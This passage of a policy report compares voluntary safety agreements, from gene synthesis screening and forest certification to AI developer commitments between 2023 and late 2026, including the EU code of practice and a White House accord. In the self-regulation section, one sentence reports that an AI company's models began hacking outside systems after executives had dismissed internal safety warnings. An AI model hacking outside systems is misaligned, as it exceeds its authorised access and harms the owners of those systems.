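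The race to the bottom didn't happen in the way Maurer feared. In November 2009 the association finished its code at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts. DNA2.0, Geneart and three other companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. The five had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The consortium's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* describes their promise to screen both the genes ordered and the customers ordering them.

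Geneart, which had backed the alternative standard, now said its practices didn't differ much from the association's code. Blue Heron, another member of the consortium, said the same of its own practices. Its chief scientific officer, John Mulligan, said the companies might not sign the same document, "but it's going to come to the same thing", according to Scientific American's *Gene-makers put forward security standards*.

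Customers and governments both gave the companies reasons not to adopt weaker screening standards. Drug companies, which buy synthetic genes, attended the Cambridge meeting with US officials and called for self-regulation, according to Bionity's *IASB Finalizes Code of Conduct for Gene Synthesis* (2009). A scandal would hurt a drug company's reputation and cost it much more than it spends on genes. The officials hoped a single code would help persuade other governments and companies to follow it. In 2010 the US health department issued its own guidance on screening, which the industry widely adopted, according to a document from the National Academies. A company that expected such guidance had little to gain from a cheaper system it might soon have to replace.

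This case is weaker evidence than the Bangladeshi one because the companies described their own screening, the consortium called its own protocol "tough", and outsiders couldn't visit shared factories to check. If one careless supplier could do great harm, the practices of the remaining fifth of the industry may have mattered more than the differences between the two codes.

### Forest certification and the cost of stricter rules

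Forest certification began when governments failed to agree on a binding forest treaty at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, according to *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?* (Cashore, Auld and colleagues, 2007). Environmental groups and their allies set up the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which lets companies label wood from forests that meet its rules on matters such as wildlife, water and workers. The industry's trade body, the American Forest & Paper Association, created a rival scheme called the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). Its rules resembled the FSC's but were easier on large forestry companies.

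*Do Private Regulations 'Ratchet Up?'* (Judge-Lord, McDermott and Cashore, 2020) compares how the FSC's and SFI's rules in the United States changed over time. Both sets of rules became more *prescriptive*, specifying in more detail what companies had to do, but the FSC's changed more, so the gap between the programmes grew. The FSC's new requirements were also more likely to cost companies money, while many of the SFI's may have benefited them.

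Here is an example with invented numbers. The activist-backed programme's rules cost a forest owner 10 per hectare and the industry-backed programme's cost 6. Each then adds ten requirements. Eight of the first programme's additions cost 0.5 each, but only two of the second's do, and the others are free:

| | Activist-backed programme | Industry-backed programme |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements added | 10 | 10 |
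| Cost before | 10 | 6 |
| Cost after | 14 | 7 |

The industry's programme appears to have kept up if we count requirements, but the gap in costs grew from 4 to 7. Judge-Lord and colleagues found the same problem in actual research, where scholars who disagreed about whether rival schemes were lowering or raising each other's standards were often defining strictness differently.

Sceptics argue that competing schemes converge on requirements that cost companies little. An industry scheme can add rules that companies would follow anyway and then point to the length of its rulebook. Environmental and industry groups that can't agree within a scheme may also settle for stricter procedures, such as more documentation, instead of limits on logging. The SFI's changes fit this objection quite well, but the FSC added costly requirements even though companies had an easier scheme available.

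A rule that costs companies little can still protect forests, though. Training loggers, for example, might reduce damage to streams and pay for itself through fewer accidents. A rule's cost is therefore a poor measure of how much it improves safety or the environment, even though it is a good measure of what a company has conceded.

The comparison also covers only what the rules require, not the state of the forests. And since both programmes existed throughout, it can't show how strict either would have become alone. New science or new laws could have led both to add rules, and campaigners would probably have pushed the FSC to do so in any case.

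### When rivalry raises standards

None of the three cases shows the race to the bottom that simple forum shopping would predict. The stricter scheme kept its terms or tightened them in Bangladesh and in forestry, and the main gene synthesis companies ended up close to the stricter code. The models of several coalitions look at how many companies join and how well the groups hold together, whereas in these cases the first scheme also influenced what the second one demanded. The cases differ in how far that influence went:

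| | Garment factories | Gene synthesis | Forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer pressure | Strong on famous brands, weak on others | Some, from drug companies | From buyers who look for a label |
| Could outsiders see the differences? | Yes for the rules, but for repairs only in shared factories | Barely | With difficulty, as even scholars disagreed |
| Mutual recognition | Of inspections in shared factories | None needed, as companies described similar practices | None, so each label required its own certificate |
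| Result | Better rules, lenient grading by the Alliance | Similar codes | Both stricter, with a growing gap |

Buyer pressure worked only where buyers had reputations to protect. Walmart joined the Alliance because shoppers, students and journalists could connect it to a factory fire. Hospitals and banks that buy AI also have reputations to protect, and they could ask developers which safety agreement they have signed. A developer that gives its model away for anyone to download has no such customers to pressure it.

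Even strong pressure mainly improved what outsiders could see. The Alliance matched the Accord's building standard, which anyone could read, but not its record of individual repairs. The SFI added requirements without adding much cost. Similarly, an AI developer in a lenient scheme might copy a stricter scheme's list of tests but keep its own view of what counts as passing them. Campaigners found the difference in Bangladesh because two schemes had assessed the same buildings. Two auditors assessing the same AI model could provide a similar check if at least one published the details.

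The order in which the schemes appeared probably mattered too. The Accord, the gene synthesis association's draft code and the FSC all came before their rivals, so critics could judge each later scheme against an existing text. No case here shows what happens when the lenient scheme comes first. Companies that have already signed an undemanding agreement might use it as a reason not to negotiate another.

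Mutual recognition saves companies from paying for two inspections, which makes it easier for them to belong to two schemes. Mutual recognition is safe when both schemes use the same standard, as they did in Bangladesh. If the standards differ and each scheme accepts the other's certificates, every company can go to the scheme with the easier standard and still claim to satisfy both. Conveners of AI agreements could avoid this by accepting each other's test results but deciding separately whether those results are good enough.

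## What AI developers promised under each convener, 2023 to early 2026

AI developers have mostly signed several safety agreements, whereas most clothing brands in Bangladesh joined one scheme or the other. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in all five main AI agreements that began between 2023 and early 2026. Each agreement had a different convener, so we can compare what the same companies promised and did under each one.

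| Agreement and convener | Companies taking part | Most specific duty | Deadline | Who checks | Delivered so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges (2023), Biden administration | 16 by July 2024 | Test models for listed dangers, using staff and outsiders | None | Nobody | Average of 53% on an outside scorecard at the end of 2024 |
| Frontier Model Forum (2023), the companies themselves | 4 founders, 6 members by the end of 2024 | Share information about threats and vulnerabilities, from 2025 | None | Nobody outside the forum | Technical reports and a sharing agreement |
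| Seoul commitments (2024), Britain and South Korea | 16, later 20 | Publish a safety framework for severe risks | February 2025 | Nobody officially | 12 frameworks by December 2025 |
| EU code of practice (2025), European Commission | 21 in full and xAI in part, as of September 2026 | Define measurable levels of risk, including one the model hasn't reached | Legal duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | The Commission | Formal requests for information |
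| India commitments (February 2026), Indian government | At least 11 | Publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI | Next summit, in Geneva in 2027 | Nobody, as companies report on themselves | Not yet due |

We can't compare how often companies turned each convener down, because a president or summit host can invite companies privately and announce only the ones that agree. The EU code is open to any developer, so everyone can see which developers haven't signed it.

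### The White House pledges

The Biden administration collected its pledges in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024.

Each company made eight promises. It would test models for dangers before release, share information about risks, and protect *model weights*, the trained parameters that would let a thief run the model. It would also reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, publish its models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change. The companies meant to keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues.

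The July text applied only to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4. A company that lagged behind the leaders could therefore sign without having to do anything. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best.

In 2025 Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no items, each using words from the pledges. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the item described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and item. They disagreed on 117, partly because the pledges were vague, and the whole team then decided those scores.

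The average was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed last, scored 13%.

Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%, but many got full marks because they didn't make audio or image models and so had nothing to label. Excluding this promise, the overall average falls to about 47%. Every company also reported what its models could do, which companies had reason to do anyway because it advertises their models.

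Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 got zero and none got full marks. The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits its other figures, since five companies with at most two of three points each can't bring the average above 21%. The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

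The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing information, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

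The scorecard can't show how much the pledges changed companies' behavior, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such pledges, partly to show what they did differently as a result.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, the month in which they signed the White House pledges. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six members got the six highest scores on the White House scorecard:

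| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the pledges in July 2023 | 7 | 69% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 45% |
| Signed in July 2024 | 1 | 13% |
| Forum members at the end of 2024 | 6 | 74% |
| Non-members | 10 | 41% |

There is little sign that signing early mattered in itself. Signing early and joining the forum both seem to go with better behaviour, but almost the same companies did both. The July signers were the six forum members plus Inflection, which scored 37%, below the September group's average.

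Membership may not have mattered much either. The forum's members are among the largest and best-known AI developers, with more staff to write safety documents and more journalists asking for them, so they might have scored just as well without the forum. Wang and colleagues also gave companies a point for belonging to a group that shared information about risks, and they awarded it largely for forum membership. But that point is worth only about 3 percentage points, so it explains little of the 34-point gap.

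The forum has published technical reports to help members write and apply the safety frameworks they promised at the Seoul summit. A trade body can be useful for this work because its members have engineers that a summit host lacks.

The forum has been slow to get its members to share information, even though the White House pledges had already committed them to it. In March 2025, twenty months after the forum began, they signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The members' worries about competition law may explain some of the delay. Three of the four founders are now planning a separate standards authority, so they evidently want something the forum hasn't provided.

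### The Seoul commitments

At the AI summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A framework explains how a company will test its models for severe risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what it will do if it finds them. In February 2025, the UK government was still adding companies to the list in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

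METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) keeps track of the results. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, came up with the idea of such policies in 2023, so it has an interest in their success. The first company published one in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. METR's report covered three policies in August 2024. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, out of the 20 that had signed by then:

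- Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the six forum members
- Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia and xAI

The twelve frameworks differ a good deal. METR looked for nine common elements, such as a level of danger that triggers extra precautions. All twelve included safeguards for released models, but only eight gave conditions for stopping the development of a model. The frameworks from Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all nine elements. Cohere's had four, and it mostly covered more ordinary risks, such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination.

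Of the signatories, 60% had published a framework, but only 30% had published one with every element on METR's list. A convener that asks only for a document lets each company decide how demanding to make it.

California has since passed a law, Senate Bill 53, that requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The European code also contains many similar provisions. A framework published today is therefore weaker evidence that a company is keeping a promise to the hosts of the Seoul summit.

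### The EU code of practice

The EU code is voluntary, but independent experts drafted it to help companies meet legal duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties have applied since August 2025 to companies that provide general-purpose AI models in Europe. The Commission published the code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

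According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and officials will mainly check whether they do follow it. Other companies have to prove their compliance in another way and may have to explain how their own measures compare with the code's. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were also expected to face smaller fines.

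This changes what a company gains by refusing to sign. In an example with invented numbers, meeting the Act's duties costs a developer 10 whether it signs or not, and proving compliance costs 2 with the code and 6 without it. Signing saves the developer 4, so it will refuse only if the code's requirements beyond the Act cost it more than 4. If the same duties were in a White House pledge with no law behind it, the developer could refuse and save the whole 10.

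A missing signature therefore matters less under the EU code than it would under a purely voluntary agreement. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Based on the example, we would expect this objection from a company that thinks the extra measures would cost more than signing would save.

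Companies can also sign individual chapters, but they lose the benefits tied to any chapter they don't sign. TechInformed reported that xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, signed only the safety chapter and criticized the rest as "overreach". No Chinese company was among the first signatories.

The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation is partly right, since refusing to sign puts a company at a disadvantage, but the pressure to be careful comes mainly from the Act. Signatories can withdraw from the code at any time but must comply with the Act to stay in the European market.

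Euronews (2025) reported about 26 initial signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the full code, plus xAI, which had signed only one chapter. A few small companies on an earlier Commission list, such as Accexible, were no longer there. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were still listed, and Meta hadn't joined.

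### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not penalise companies for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine companies up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

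These penalties fall on the company that breaks the rules, unlike a general threat of new regulation. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion. If skipping a precaution would save it €100 million and the fine were the only risk, the company would be better off taking the precaution if it saw at least a 7% chance of the full fine.

Even that chance depends on someone noticing, and the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

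Companies began to respond before the powers took effect. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that at the end of July OpenAI published an account of how its safety practices matched the code.

In late August the Commission used its new powers for the first time, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented model theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, didn't name the developers it asked, but said that some developers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

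The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules, including some that hadn't answered its earlier, informal questions. A company that ignores a formal request can get a second one, and then a fine if it still doesn't reply.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed afterwards, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked even though both companies had signed the code.

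In an open letter, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to go beyond requests for information and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also pointed out that the strictest duties still depend on what companies say about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify it. Even so, the Commission can demand answers from companies, which nobody could do under the 2023 pledges. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) drew a similar contrast between the EU and the White House accord of September 2026.

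### The India commitments

On 19 February 2026, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at a summit India was hosting. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory From Consensus to Capability* (2026), a consultancy's account, names eleven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket.

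The companies made two promises:

- To publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI, which governments could use to study its effects on jobs and skills. These are due by the next summit.
- To improve the way they test AI systems in different languages and cultures, especially those that existing tests neglect. Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*, describes plans for shared tools and benchmarks.

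Only the second of these commitments has much to do with safety, although Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called both safety commitments. The statistics promised in the first might help governments prepare for job losses, but they wouldn't make any model safer. The second is more relevant because a model that refuses dangerous requests in English might not refuse them in Tamil, and better testing could reveal this. But it doesn't set a passing score or oblige a company to hold back a model that does badly.

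Neither promise would be much of a burden for these companies. They already have the usage data and a commercial reason to make their products work well in Indian languages. The companies are to report their progress through existing channels, such as a voluntary reporting scheme linked to the G7's code of conduct for AI.

### Did the convener make the difference?

The companies promised safety frameworks in Seoul and usage statistics in New Delhi, but this difference is weak evidence that Britain and South Korea were tougher conveners than India, because the two summits were 21 months apart and much else had changed. A British host might not have got new safety promises in 2026 either. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the summits began in Britain in 2023 by focusing on the most extreme risks of advanced AI and gradually took on other subjects. Axios' *India AI summit sees bevy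 of U.S. deals* (2026) described the New Delhi summit as a place for governments to do business with AI companies. The head of the American delegation there also rejected global governance of AI.

India seems to have influenced the subjects of the companies' promises, though we can't tell whether another host would have got more from them. India wanted AI to work for developing countries, and the companies promised to test their systems in neglected languages. This was not a central promise under any of the other four conveners.

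The mix of companies also distorts comparisons between conveners. The five companies that took part in everything did well for both the White House and the Seoul hosts, and the rest did much worse for both:

| | The five companies in all five agreements | Other signatories |
|---|---|---|
| White House scorecard, end of 2024 | 76% on average | 43% on average |
| Seoul framework published by December 2025 | 5 of 5 | 7 of 15 |

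The two rows measure different things, so we can't use them to compare how well the conveners did. But within each row, the gap between the two groups of companies is large. If we judge conveners by the share of companies that kept their promises, one who invited only the five would probably look much more successful than one who invited everybody, without having changed any company's behaviour.

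A better approach is to follow one company across conveners. Meta signed the White House pledges, joined the Frontier Model Forum, published a framework after Seoul, refused the EU code in July 2025 and signed the India commitments seven months later. Because Meta signed again so soon, it can't simply have turned against voluntary agreements. Unlike the other agreements, the EU code was backed by a law, and its demands were more detailed. Meta's case can't show which difference led to the refusal, and a company might well accept a detailed text from a convener that couldn't enforce it.

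xAI shows that content matters even when the convener stays the same. It accepted one chapter of the EU code and refused the other two, from the same convener and at the same time. The Commission's reputation, its legal powers and the political situation were identical for all three chapters, so only their content can explain the difference. The legal background probably still affected xAI's calculations, since each chapter it left out meant proving compliance some other way.

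The deadline set at Seoul is the best evidence that a convener without legal powers changed what companies did. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their frameworks in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. The final EU code and the California law came later, so neither can explain the timing. The companies might have published frameworks eventually without Seoul, as the first few had done, but three of them doing so in the same month would be an unlikely coincidence. The White House pledges had no deadline or required document, so we can't look for a similar effect there. The effect may have come from the deadline rather than the hosts, and another convener might have achieved the same by setting a fixed date for a public document.

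The EU's new powers offer a chance to compare the same convener with and without enforcement. The Commission, the code and most of the signatories stayed the same when the powers took effect in August 2026. Within weeks, companies that had been free to ignore informal questions about copyright had a legal duty to answer. But several serious safety incidents had occurred shortly before, so some companies might have become more forthcoming anyway. To learn whether enforcement changed their behaviour, the Commission would need to compare their answers with those it received before August and check that the answers were true.

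Model security may provide the clearest test. The signatories promised the White House that they would protect model weights, but eleven of the 16 had published no evidence of doing so by the end of 2024. The Commission is now asking some leading developers about model security and can fine them if they don't answer. If any of those eleven are among them and can describe precautions they already had in 2024, their low scores reflected secrecy. If the precautions date from the summer of 2026, the threat of enforcement more likely prompted them than the promise to the White House did.

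## Three conveners in the autumn of 2026

Most AI agreements between 2023 and early 2026 began months apart, so companies rarely had to choose between conveners. In the autumn of 2026, the White House, King Charles and three of the developers were all convening at once, which makes it easier to see whether AI companies go forum shopping.

### From one regulator to three separate efforts

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an AI watchdog modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for brokers that works under a federal agency. Officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled. 李 attributes this to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, while Stan attributes it to insufficient support inside the administration. Both accounts could be true, since opposition from two famous chief executives could have given more influence to officials who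 already had doubts.

The three efforts then took shape within weeks:

- On 15 September, OpenAI announced that it was working on a standards body with its rivals, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).
- In mid-September, King Charles hosted AI leaders at Dumfries House, a country house in Scotland.
- On 24 September, The Information reported the three companies' plan for a body without government oversight.
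- On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- On 3 December, the White House published deadlines for the accord.
- On 4 December, the Ditchley Foundation published the Dumfries House Principles.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Besides setting standards for testing, incident reports and auditors, the companies' planned authority would spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises, according to 李. That could be useful, because the 2023 White House pledges were worded so vaguely that researchers found it hard to judge whether companies had kept them.

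The authority's powers are largely undecided. 信報財經新聞's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* describes the planned standards as voluntary, and the founders haven't set out what would happen to a company that broke them. They also haven't settled who can join. The authority would define which models count as "frontier", and its planners don't expect to assess Meta's models in the first round.

They also haven't agreed how to share the work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department centre that already tests some advanced models. Some members of the authority's working group think CAISI lacks the resources to keep up and want to add their own tests, while others haven't decided whether the authority should test models at all.

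Whether a second tester makes the public safer depends on how people use the two results. Suppose each tester has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. If a model has to pass both tests, a dangerous one has a 9% chance of getting through. If passing either test is enough, that chance rises to 51%, which is worse than the 30% with one tester.

According to 李, the working group has discussed candidates from both parties to lead the authority, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden. One possible scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and also advises CAISI. He could help the two testers coordinate, but outsiders might doubt his independence from OpenAI. The group hadn't yet approached some of the people on its list.

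The founders hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No launch had been reported by early December.

### The White House accord

President Trump hosted the lunch where the companies agreed to the accord, but one of the signatories wrote the first draft. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg had the idea while talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Huang gathered support for it. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text.

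Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the one-page accord, though some reports list xAI, SpaceX's AI business, instead of SpaceX. The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). As the later deadlines show, these are technical safety controls, an internal team to monitor safety, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board.

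The September text had no dates. The companies agreed to these with the White House's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs:

| Deadline | What each company has promised | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes it |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Only if the company names the auditor |
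| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of the board to meet and check compliance | Hardly, since a company can aim to meet and not do so |

The roadmap is the closest thing here to the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul. Setting a fixed date for a public document seems to have been effective there. But each company decides what goes into its own roadmap.

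LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls the deadlines binding, while Stan says the pledges remain voluntary. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Nobody has announced a penalty for missing a deadline, so the deadlines are voluntary in practice.

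Who drafted the text matters because people who see a president's name on a safety agreement may assume that the government set the terms. Something similar happened when Microsoft's document format became an international standard after a smaller body had approved it. But the White House did make the accord more demanding in December by getting the companies to accept dates.

### Why Microsoft and Amazon did not sign

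Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Neither is known to have given a reason.

Both companies signed the 2023 White House pledges, the Seoul commitments and the EU code of practice, so they can't object to safety agreements in general. They are also unlikely to have refused because the accord was too demanding, since the EU code has more detailed requirements and a regulator that can impose fines.

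They may have disliked signing a competitor's text, or wanted more time because Zuckerberg's draft was only about a week old. They may also have thought the accord was meant for other companies, although it would be odd to include Nvidia, which is best known for its chips, and leave out Microsoft. These are guesses, and the two companies may have had different reasons.

### The Dumfries House Principles

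King Charles asked the AI leaders at Dumfries House to consider championing a set of principles together. The Ditchley Foundation then ran confidential talks for more than two months. The king later spoke of "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", according to LaCasse. Confidentiality is one of the conditions that help a go-between succeed, but nobody outside the talks knows what the participants disagreed about or whether anyone made concessions.

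*King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the summit's principles. They describe AI as an essential engine of human progress that must serve people and the environment, and they call caution at the frontier common sense. Under the principles, AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and those with power over it should be accountable. Its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, and it should lead to more fulfilling work and wider access to education.

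A developer could agree that caution is common sense and then release a risky model without clearly breaking any of these principles. News reports also differ in how they describe the principles on human control. According to ABC News, humans must always be in control of AI. The Straits Times reports that humans should keep responsibility for the most consequential decisions. A company could accept responsibility for a system that acts too fast for anyone to stop, even though it couldn't claim to control that system.

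Reports also differ on whether the companies signed. LaCasse writes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia were among those to "sign on", and cites the BBC for a list of signatories that includes Microsoft. But the organisers don't mention signatures. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) refers to people who "contributed to the development of the Principles", including participants from those five companies and Amazon. D'Cruz (2026), in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, likewise thanks contributors on behalf of the king's charity. George Osborne of OpenAI said the company welcomed the principles, which is not the same as promising to follow them.

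The organisers' accounts are better evidence, because the organisers ran the process and had good reason to advertise any signatures. The companies most likely helped write the principles and endorsed them in general terms, without formally signing anything.

### How the three compare

| | Standards Authority | White House accord | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | President Trump | King Charles, with the Ditchley Foundation |
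| Most specific content | Planned standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Hire an external auditor | AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" |
| Deadlines | Hoped-for launch by early 2027 | 31 December and 31 January | None |
| Who checks | Certified auditors, perhaps also the authority | Auditors and board committees that each company chooses | Nobody |
| Penalties | Undecided | None announced | None |
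| Status in early December 2026 | Planned | Signed, first deadlines approaching | Published |

The companies' involvement also varies:

| Company | Standards Authority | White House accord | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Founders | Signed | Contributed |
| Nvidia | No known role | Signed | Contributed |
| Meta | Outside the expected first round | Signed | Not named |
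| SpaceX | No known role | Signed | Not named |
| Microsoft, Amazon | No known role | Did not sign | Contributed |

Ditchley also mentions "other major technology companies" without naming them, so Meta and SpaceX may have taken part in its talks.

The king brought in two companies that the White House didn't, but he asked less of them. James Arroyo, Ditchley's director, believes that nobody else could have brought the group together. Even if that is right, it shows only that the king can get companies to attend a meeting, because they had little to lose by coming.

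### The argument over self-regulation

The best argument for these voluntary efforts is speed. The companies signed the accord about a week after Zuckerberg had the idea, and are supposed to have auditors three months after signing. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would take 18 months to come into effect, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A voluntary audit in January could find problems long before one required by law.

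Supporters also argue that companies have their own good reasons to be careful. Trump said, "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," and predicted that they would police each other. At the same lunch, Huang said that safety is how companies earn trust.

This argument works for some precautions but not for others. Suppose an accident would cost a company 50 and everyone else 500, and a precaution costs 1. If the precaution cuts the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, it saves the company 1.5 on average, so self-interest is enough reason to take it. If it cuts the chance by 1 point, it saves the company only 0.5, so the company won't take it, even though it would save everyone else 5.

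It is also hard to see how the companies could police each other under the accord. Each will choose its own auditor, and none of the deadlines requires it to show its rivals what the auditor finds.

Critics doubt that internal controls are enough. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the lunch that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives can ignore the dangers that an internal monitoring team finds. The accord's auditors and board committees might make such warnings harder to ignore, if they hear about them and are willing to act.

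Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation wasn't enough, and on 4 December published an open letter asking Congress for a standalone AI regulator. According to 李, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum criticized companies and policymakers for sometimes setting up a new body to answer public worries, whether or not it solves the problem.

Some of the accord's signatories don't regard it as a substitute for law either. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it only "a start", though they may have different next steps in mind. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, seemed more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations".

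### Forum shopping, division of labour or duplication

There are three plausible explanations for why so many conveners were active at once. The companies might have been forum shopping, the conveners might have been usefully dividing the work, or the efforts might have largely duplicated one another with little downside.

A company that was forum shopping for the easiest terms would join only the least demanding effort. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic took part in all three and had first wanted federal oversight, so they don't fit this pattern. They may still hope to write lenient standards for themselves, but they could have stopped at the accord if they wanted to do as little as possible.

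Microsoft and Amazon contributed to the vaguest text and didn't sign the one with auditors, which seems to fit the pattern better, but they also accepted the EU code, which is stricter than either text.

Meta is the most suspicious case. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, helped to block a public-private regulator and then drafted a voluntary accord with no penalties, which goes further than choosing among conveners. However, the accord includes outside auditors and independent board oversight. In the economic model of forum shopping, even a company that wants a friendly certifier has to make some concessions to be believed. Meta may have included these measures for that reason, or Zuckerberg may have sincerely thought the industry should adopt them.

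The planned authority's founders don't expect to assess Meta's models at first and haven't offered Meta an agreement, so Meta's absence isn't evidence of forum shopping.

The three efforts could complement one another. The principles set out broad aims, the accord makes specific people at each company responsible for safety, and the authority would provide common methods for testing and auditing.

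But the steps are in the wrong order. The companies are to hire auditors by 31 December, while the authority that would decide who is qualified to audit them may not launch until 2027. The companies are also due to set their own internal standards by 31 January, perhaps before the authority has written any common ones. If the conveners had planned this together, they would probably have started with the standards. The companies could still fix this by agreeing to switch to certified auditors and common standards later.

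All six signatories of the accord, counting xAI as part of SpaceX, had already published safety frameworks by December 2025, so some of the accord's promises may describe what the companies already do. An external auditor is more likely to be new, because outside testers have usually had access to only one release at a time.

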